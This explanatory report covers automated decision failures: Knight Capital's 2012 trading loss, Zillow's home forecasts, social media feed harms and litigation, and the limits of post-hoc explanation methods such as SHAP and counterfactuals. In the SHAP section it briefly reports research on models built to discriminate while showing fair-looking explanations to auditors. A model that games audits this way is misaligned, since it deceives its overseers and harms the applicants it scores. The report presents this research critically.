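Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because it made a mistake installing software. The software was conventional code with fixed rules, which Knight's own engineers had written and changed over the years, so the loss came from a deployment error rather than a model that people couldn't understand.

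The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, traces the fault back nine years. Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent one or more smaller orders to exchanges to fill them. In 2003 Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

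In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on July 27, technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the missed server, the setting still activated Power Peg.

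At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but Power Peg kept sending orders from the eighth for shares that customers had already received. Senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account that held unmatched trades but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

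Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders on those servers then activated Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

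### Why traders need limits before explanations

A good explanation at 8:01 could have saved Knight. The e-mails named the faulty function, and staff had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened. An accurate diagnosis after the opening would also have stopped the engineers from removing the wrong code. But the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so spending ten minutes reading even a perfect explanation would have cost about $100 million.

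Knight allowed the account where the unwanted trades piled up to hold at most $2 million, but it hadn't connected this limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router in about one second, without anyone needing to know what Power Peg was.

Halting a healthy system also costs money, so a firm has to decide how likely a fault must be to justify a halt. It can calculate this threshold the same way as the one for a sepsis alarm. If a needless halt costs $1 million in lost business (an invented figure) and a missed fault costs $460 million, the firm should stop trading whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 1/461, or about 0.2%. The engineers could have been that sure something was wrong without finding the cause.

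But a limit only helps if it measures what is going wrong. Knight capped the price of its orders at 9.5% above or below the best price in the market. That cap couldn't stop millions of orders at ordinary prices, and it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown the mismatch. A second technician's check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

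Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices to the market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

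### Zillow's price forecasts

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018. It based each offer largely on the price it expected the house to sell for some months later, then made light repairs and relisted it. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to sell them for.

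Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He said Zillow could have blamed unusual events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would have been naive to expect no more surprises. He didn't attribute the closure to the models' opacity. Zillow had also struggled to find enough workers to renovate the houses it bought, so it held them for longer while prices moved.

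Errors with a common cause are a danger here too. Suppose a company buys 10,000 houses at $350,000 each and its forecasts are typically off by 5%, or $17,500. If the errors are independent, overestimates mostly cancel underestimates, and the typical error on the total is $17,500 × √10,000, or $1.75 million. If the market falls and every forecast is 5% too high, the company loses $175 million, a hundred times as much.

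An explanation of a single Zillow offer might have listed the number of bedrooms and recent sales on the same street. Those details could all have been right even if the assumption about the following spring's market was wrong. Regularly comparing forecasts with sale prices would have helped Zillow more, as would a cap on how many houses it could own before those comparisons came in. Unlike Knight, Zillow had enough time for people to make such checks and act on them.

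### How well financial firms understand their AI

In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, published a survey of about 120 firms. Three-quarters already used AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partially, largely because they had bought models from other companies. The firms were judging their own understanding, and a bank that has never tested a vendor's model might overrate how well it understands it. The survey also predates the recent spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

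Unnamed sources told Reuters that American examiners were asking banks similar questions, including how they use AI in lending and whether they have "kill switches" to shut it off, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026). Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October they were also asking whether banks could trace AI agents' decisions and keep people involved in the important ones.

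The main US guidance on models dates from April 17, 2026, when three banking regulators replaced a version from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should match their scrutiny to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business it affects. Validation includes checking that the model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. Options for checking the design include measures of interpretability and comparison with other models. A bank should still validate a model it buys, even if the vendor won't share the code.

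The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models makes a bank unsafe. It doesn't cover software that only follows fixed rules, so it wouldn't apply to a program like Knight's router. At the same time, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

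The April guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents. On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for those, called "Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors examiners may weigh, including how serious and reversible a decision is, how independently the system acts, and whether the bank can explain or trace its outputs. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. The framework imposes no new requirements. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for misbehaving agents among its notable themes.

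Conventional credit-scoring models remain under the April guidance, which measures materiality mainly by a model's importance to the bank. A model for a small loan product could therefore get light scrutiny even if an applicant who was wrongly refused would lose her home.

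## When does a platform's recommendation stop being a low-stakes decision?

A social media feed makes hundreds of decisions about a person in an evening, while a lender or a hospital may make only a few in a year. Each of the feed's decisions determines only which post the person sees next. Burkart and Huber's view that recommenders can do without explanations fits any one of these decisions well, but fits less well when the same person gets thousands of similar posts or is already unwell. The stakes also rise when a post is itself dangerous or when a feed shifts public opinion.

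### How a feed ranks posts

The system first gathers candidate posts, often a thousand or more, from accounts the user follows and from strangers whose posts similar users liked. A machine-learned model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in ways such as liking it, replying to it, watching it to the end or hiding it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight for that reaction, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to moderators −369.

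Suppose a feed has two videos to choose from and counts only two reactions. Watching to the end has a weight of +1, and pressing "not interested" has a negative weight that the company must choose. All the numbers are invented.

| Video | Chance she watches to the end | Chance she presses "not interested" | Score if pressing it counts −2 | Score if pressing it counts −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 40% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
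| Loneliness | 70% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The user sees the video about loneliness first if the weight is −2, and the cookery video first if it is −5. The order flips at about −3.3, although nothing about her or the videos has changed. A list of what she watched last week would explain the predictions, but it wouldn't show her that someone at the company had decided how much her objections count.

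Her reaction then becomes new training data. If she watches the loneliness video to the end, the model might raise its prediction for the next one like it from 70% to 75%, which would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.55 at the first weight. The data doesn't show whether she enjoyed the video or was too upset to scroll on. It also doesn't show how she would have reacted to videos the feed left out, much as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

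When a feed starts the next video as soon as a user swipes, the user hasn't chosen that video, so the feed's ranking is closer to an automated decision than to decision support.

### Many similar posts to one person

One poor suggestion wastes a second of the user's time, so its severity in the expected-harm model is close to zero. Many poor suggestions don't necessarily add up to a large harm. Suppose a teenager watches 300 short videos a day and 5% of them, or 15, are about sadness. That is about 5,500 a year, and if each did one cent's worth of harm, the total would be $55.

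But this calculation assumes that each video does the same harm regardless of what came before it. The hundredth sad video in a week may do much more harm than the first, especially to someone who is getting sadder. A sequence of recommendations could then do serious harm even if no single recommendation is a serious error.

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission made this kind of harm the subject of a case against TikTok. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which people who interact with one type of video get more of it, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the harm can build up even if every video complies with the platform's rules.

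A gradual change in a viewer's feed is hard for anyone outside the company to notice. The viewer sees the videos one at a time and may not remember what her feed used to look like. A moderator who checks any one of the videos will correctly leave it up. Only the platform has the full record of what it showed her.

TikTok tries to break up such sequences with what its 2025 risk report calls "dispersion models", which avoid recommending a run of similar videos on themes that could become a problem through repetition. The report rates the wider group of risks to users' well-being as medium-high in severity and likely to occur, and says that TikTok's safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium. Isola objects that the report doesn't say how much repetition TikTok tolerates. The report also supports the lower rating with the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed, which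 can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

### A vulnerable user

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. After an inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the material she saw had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, and that the platforms' algorithms had produced binge periods of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for.

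In her last six months, Molly saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100 (13%, or nearly 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. These figures don't separate posts Instagram recommended from posts she looked for herself. At an inquest in England, a coroner establishes how someone died but can't decide whether a company is legally liable.

A Meta executive told the inquest that most of the posts she was shown in court were safe for teenagers, but apologised for some that had broken Instagram's rules. A Pinterest executive admitted that the image-sharing site had not been safe when Molly used it.

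Pinterest had sent Molly an e-mail offering "10 depression pins you might like". The subject line was close to an explanation, since it showed which interest the system had detected. The system was probably right about the interest, but it wrongly treated a sign of illness as a taste. The girl herself was the person least able to object, and her family, who could have objected, didn't see what she was seeing.

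Later studies have found similar patterns in what vulnerable people see. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers. Posts close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, compared with 3.3% for the rest. Meta's researchers could not tell whether the posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers sought out the posts. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) found that TikTok showed 42 people with eating disorders over four times as many dieting videos as 49 people without, although the first group was only slightly more likely to "like" them. But likes are only one signal, and the first group may have spent longer watching.

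People interviewed for *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content*, a study for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, said upsetting posts appeared even after they had taken steps to avoid them. These accounts are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that such users lack control over what they see more than they lack explanations for it.

### A dangerous post

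Some content can do severe harm the first time someone sees it. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in December 2021 after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people try to make themselves pass out. Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that its For You feed had recommended a video of the challenge to Nylah. TikTok has said that the challenge is older than its platform and was never a trend there.

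A trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. In August 2024 a federal appeals court revived much of it. The court reasoned that when TikTok's algorithm picks a video for someone who hasn't searched for it, the recommendation is TikTok's own expression as well as the uploader's. It suggested the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video through a search.

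*Anderson v. TikTok* decided only that Section 230 didn't block the mother's claims over the girl's death. At that stage the judges had to assume that her factual allegations were true, so the ruling didn't establish that TikTok caused the death. Other American courts have read Section 230 as protecting platforms' recommendations too.

A dangerous video is easier to catch than a harmful sequence of videos because a moderator or another viewer can recognise it without knowing anything about the feed. A ten-year-old may not recognise the danger, and an accurate notice that the video was popular with children her age might have made the dare more attractive to her. The useful safeguards are removing the video or at least keeping it out of children's recommendations.

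### The 2026 trials

Thousands of American families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over harm to young people. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury found against Meta in March 2026, and a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026), the New Mexico jury found Meta liable for harm to children, and the penalties totaled $942 million. A separate $25 billion order against Meta in that state concerned its use of people's data.

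The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

No other young person's case in the Los Angeles series has reached a verdict. The next plaintiff settled with three of the companies and dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., had settled with all four companies by November 2. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) adds that the first school district chosen for trial also settled, and that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state and territory and to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers.

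The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and a settlement doesn't establish that they did. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that settlements are part of testing such cases and that the company stands by its record, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

Many claims are still unresolved. In August a federal appeals court let more than 3,000 lawsuits continue. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said it had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal at that stage because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued. In mid-November lawyers were still arguing over witnesses for a school district's federal trial, according to *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight* (Atkins, 2026). *Texas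 Appeals Court Delays TikTok Safety Trial* (Brewer, 2026) reports that a Texas appeals court has paused another trial, over claims that TikTok exposed children to harmful content and misrepresented its safety.

The K.G.M. verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from ranking. S.J. and K.D.B., for example, blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep people watching regardless of the order of the posts. Video length may also matter. Analyse & Tal's Danish analysis, *What the tech giants don't want you to know*, found that people who see more short videos on YouTube spend more time there, though people who stay longer will also see more videos. If autoplay caused most of the harm, even a perfect explanation of why each video appeared would not have revealed that.

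### Effects on a whole public

A feed could also influence an election without noticeably harming any one user. If it changed one vote in 200 on a platform with 10 million voters, it would change 50,000 votes. Each of those voters would have their own reasons for their choice and no reason to think anything had gone wrong. The only way to detect the effect is to change the feed for some people at random and compare them with the rest.

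Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Two later teams ran experiments on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) reported theirs in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts as they loaded, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

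| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, three months | Newest posts first instead of ranked posts | Less time on the platforms; no detectable change in political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | Ranked posts or newest posts first | People who switched to ranking became more conservative on some issues; switching it off had no comparable effect |
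| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, ten days | More or fewer posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms | A shift of about 2 points in feelings towards the other party, on a 100-point scale |

Meta cited its study and others from the same project as evidence that its platforms' key features alone don't cause harmful polarisation. The X result is a reason to be careful with that conclusion. People on X's ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts after the ranking stopped. Facebook's users had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment removed it, so three months without it might not undo any effect it had. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also noted that Meta had made emergency changes around the election to limit misinformation, so the ranked feed in the study wasn't the usual one.

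Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in only ten days, but they deliberately changed how one kind of post was ranked. Their result shows that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents. We can't tell from it how much X's own ranking had already affected those feelings, or how long the change would last.

Some audits suggest that recommendations add little to what people already want. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) trained automated accounts on the viewing histories of real YouTube users. Some accounts then continued with the videos the user had actually watched, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos, which implies that users' own choices accounted for much of the partisan content they saw. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 Americans and found that YouTube rarely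 recommended extremist channels to people who didn't already subscribe to such channels. Most of the audience for those channels already held resentful views about race or gender.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely turned moderate viewers into extremists in the period the studies covered. It is less reassuring about someone like Molly Russell, because a feed that gives people only what they seem to want could pass both audits and still harm someone whose wants are a symptom of illness. None of these experiments or audits measured depression or self-harm in teenagers, so they can't settle the medical question in the American lawsuits.

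### What the EU requires of a feed

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and why some count more than others. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. These disclosures cover the system as a whole, and the article doesn't entitle a user to know why a particular post appeared.

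The other duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors and to people's mental well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. They must also pay for independent audits. TikTok has had this status since April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

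Hardly anyone on TikTok uses the feed without profiling. An unnamed EU official put the share at 0.2% of users, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report based on Politico's coverage. Some users may have tried that feed and preferred the personalised one, and others may not know it exists. Whatever the reason, an option that users have to find and turn on will protect very few of them.

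Most of the recent enforcement has been under the systemic-risk duties. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender as parts of that design. In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Instagram and Facebook, as MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports.

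The November case is the first to directly target a recommender that learns from users' activity. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. This complaint is about how the weights are set, as in the choice between −2 and −5 in the invented example. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

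These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can reply before the Commission decides. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it said that the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" (Boston 25 News, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The EU has accused TikTok of breaking its rules five times but has not yet fined it (Világgazdaság).

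Commenting on the February findings, the law firm Slaughter and May asked what the Commission needs to prove before it can force a platform to redesign itself. The Commission's case rests on duties to assess and reduce risks, so it may not have to show that the feed harmed any particular person. But it should have to show that the redesign would help, because changing a feed can have unwanted effects. When Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by about two-thirds. TikTok could run a similar test of the Commission's proposals on a random sample of adults and count how often they still get runs of similar videos.

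### "Why am I seeing this?"

Some platforms offer a notice about individual posts even though Article 27 doesn't require one. Xnet's *More transparency*, a guide to users' rights, explains where to find it. On Instagram, users open the three-dot menu at the top of a post. On TikTok, they press and hold the video and choose "Why this video" from the menu.

Platforms don't appear to publish how often people open these notices. The closest evidence concerns other optional tools. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026), which draws on documents from the US lawsuits, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. It also reports that only 1.5% of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025. People may open a notice more often, since it takes less commitment than a time limit.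 But the notice sits behind a menu, and in studies people showed little interest in explanations of everyday software even when researchers asked them directly.

Suppose the teenager who gets 15 sad videos a day opens the notice on every one of them. Each notice correctly gives the reason that she has watched similar videos. None of them shows that she got 450 such videos this month, up from 90 the month before, or that she would have seen far fewer if "not interested" counted for more. A notice about one post explains only one decision, so it can be completely faithful and still leave out the harm.

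A monthly summary of her feed would be more useful. It could show how the share of each theme had changed and how much of the change followed from her own searches. TikTok already has the data. It might help an adult who has begun to worry about what she watches, or a parent whose child agrees to share the summary. It might do little for a teenager who is already depressed, and it could upset her. It would also have to name the theme, so the platform would be telling her what it had inferred about her state of mind.

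Outsiders could look for harmful sequences of recommendations across many users at once. Abdelaziz and Goga (2026) evaluated 48,511 notices that explained advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, so researchers can check what platforms tell people on a large scale. To find harmful sequences, researchers would need records of what each person saw over weeks or months, with privacy safeguards. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access even to public data, according to the American Society of International Law.

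The auditors that platforms pay under the DSA could also act as a check. But according to the digital rights group EFF, TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not assess whether the company had met its systemic-risk duties because the Commission was already investigating them.

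## How are explanations of opaque systems produced, and how can they mislead?

When nobody can follow how a system reached an output, a separate program or the system itself can produce an explanation afterwards. This post-hoc explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is hard to check because the obvious test is to compare the explanation with the system's actual process, which nobody can follow.

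A common way to explain an opaque model is to build a simple model that imitates it and measure how often the two agree. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call this agreement fidelity in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. If the simple model matches 95% of a credit model's decisions, then in one case out of 20 it explains a decision the lender never made. Even when the two agree, their reasons may differ. The simple model might refuse people for short credit histories while the credit model refuses mostly the same people for being young.

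Four kinds of post-hoc explanation are common: feature contributions, counterfactuals, heat maps and reasons written by a language model.

### Feature contributions

A feature is one of a model's inputs, such as income. Feature contributions take the gap between one applicant's score and the average score and divide it among her features. A widely used method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It needs the model, the applicant's data and a sample of other people's data. It then applies a formula from game theory, named after Lloyd Shapley, that shares a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds:

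φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum covers every group of features S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the size of the group. v(S) is the score the model would give on average if only the features in S were known. The last bracket is therefore the change in that average score when feature i is also known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

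Suppose a credit model uses two features, income and credit history, and its average score is 600. It would give an applicant 640 based on her income alone, 560 based on her credit history alone, and 580 based on both. The features can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half.

| What the model learns first | Change from income | Change from credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 640 − 600 = +40 | 580 − 640 = −60 |
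| Credit history | 580 − 560 = +20 | 560 − 600 = −40 |
| Average (the contribution) | +30 | −50 |

The contributions sum to −20, the difference between her score and the average. With two features the program needs only four scores, but with 24 it would need nearly 17 million, so in practice it estimates the contributions.

Most models can't process an application with blanks in it, so the program has to fill in the features it treats as unknown, often with values taken at random from other applicants. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that this creates applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model's training data contained no such applicants, yet its output for them affects the explanation. They cite Dylan Slack and others, who built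 models that discriminated against realistic applicants but not against the artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

The program can instead take values only from applicants who resemble her. This avoids creating impossible applicants, but it can credit a feature the model doesn't use, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. An examiner looking for proxies might want to see that, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know what the model did with her data.

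### What a contribution leaves out

The applicant's income contributed +30 to her score, measured against the average applicant. This figure doesn't show how the model treats incomes above hers, so earning more might not raise her score.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of a model with one input, x, and the output 2 − (x − 1)². Both x and the output average 0 across the population. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x contributes +2. Seeing that her above-average x helped her, she might decide to increase it. But her output is already the highest the model can give, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1.

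*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on methods that explain a model's output by assigning each feature a contribution. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and which treat each feature separately when the model simply adds up its features. For models as flexible as neural networks, these contributions can be no better than a random guess at showing whether raising a feature would raise the output. Nor does a contribution of zero show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers had made that inference about the rules for admitting patients.

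The theorem shows that, in the worst case, two models can share the same contributions and respond in opposite ways to a change. A particular bank's model may still behave as its contributions suggest. For a linear model, such as a scheme that adds up points, the contributions do point the right way. A lender that wants to know how a higher income would affect the output can change the income and run the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues found can work better than more complicated methods.

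Contributions also describe the model, not the world. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, and a reader could wrongly conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia. Burkart and Huber note that a list of important features conveys a sense of causality to readers.

### Different reasons for the same refusal

The four scores in the credit example can support other explanations. One could start from the average and add a single feature, or start from the full application and remove a single feature.

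| Method | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the average | +40 | −40 |
| Take one feature away from the full application | +20 | −60 |
| Shapley | +30 | −50 |

The two features matter equally under the first method, while credit history matters three times as much as the other feature under the second. Both results are accurate answers to different questions, as are the two versions of the refusal letter under Regulation B.

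LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, don't produce Shapley values. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Most had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work, and they had no agreed way to decide which method to believe.

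Even one method can produce different explanations depending on how the lender organises its data. Suppose the lender records the same credit history under two names. Kumar and colleagues show that the version of the Shapley method that accounts for links between inputs will then divide the contributions differently, even though every applicant's score stays the same. Credit history's contribution goes from a single −50 to about −23 for each entry, and income's drops from +30 to about +27. As with the six measures of recent borrowing, splitting a factor this way can push it down the list of reasons in a refusal letter.

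*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. It counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and it gives examples in which a relevant feature gets a value of zero while an irrelevant one doesn't. This matters more to readers who want to know which features help guarantee a prediction than to those who want each feature's average effect, which is what Shapley values measure.

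### Counterfactuals

A typical counterfactual explanation is "with $5,000 more income you would have been approved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations for automated decisions, since a lender can provide them without publishing its model.

The program starts with the applicant's data and searches for the smallest change that would produce the result she wanted. Somebody has to decide what "smallest" means, for example how much extra income counts as equal to an extra year in a job.

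Wachter and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would have had to be different for each student to get an average prediction. The table shows the answers for one Black student under three measures of distance.

| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
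| The student's actual record | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Distance in raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Distance adjusted for how much each feature varies | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Adjusted distance that favours changing few features | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first answer requires a grade average well above 4, the usual maximum, and all three require the student to be white. The student can't act on this advice, but a regulator could use it as evidence that the network lowers its scores for Black students.

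Newer methods try to screen out impossible counterfactuals. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) checks whether a counterfactual is valid (it would change the model's output), plausible (its new values resemble real people's) and actionable (it changes only features the person is willing to change). A method that does well on one of these criteria may do badly on another. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, therefore uses several measures and warns that no single one is enough.

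A plausible counterfactual can still be poor advice, because changing one feature often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. According to a counterfactual explanation, he would qualify if he earned $100,000 or had savings of $30,000. But if people in his position save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to his savings, so he would qualify with a salary of $85,000 rather than $100,000.

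A counterfactual explanation can also understate what an applicant needs to change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) considers an applicant who is told she needs more income and finds a better-paid job. Changing jobs resets her length of employment to zero, so she may be refused again if the model counts it. If she had stayed and waited for a raise, her length of employment would have grown, and a smaller increase in income might have been enough.

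To give reliable advice, the lender would have to know how income, savings and employment affect one another. This is still a problem, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats the warning that counterfactuals show people what they need to reach but not how to reach it. Barocas and colleagues add that the model may have changed by the time someone reapplies. They also worry that a lender with several true counterfactuals could pick the one that suits its own interests.

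Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the links between features. They argue that this matters less when someone is checking her data for mistakes, because a mistake in one entry needn't affect the rest. If a credit bureau has mixed up an applicant with a stranger, the explanation "without the unpaid debt you would have been approved" gives her exactly the information she needs.

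### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output. Making one requires the image and the trained network. In the simplest method, a program calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect.

A map of the image regions that influenced a classifier can expose an obvious fault. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which a map would reveal by highlighting the snow instead of the animal. A map is less informative when it highlights the place a reader expects. If it highlights part of the lung on a chest X-ray, the network may have responded to a collapsed lung, or to the drain that a doctor had already inserted to treat it.

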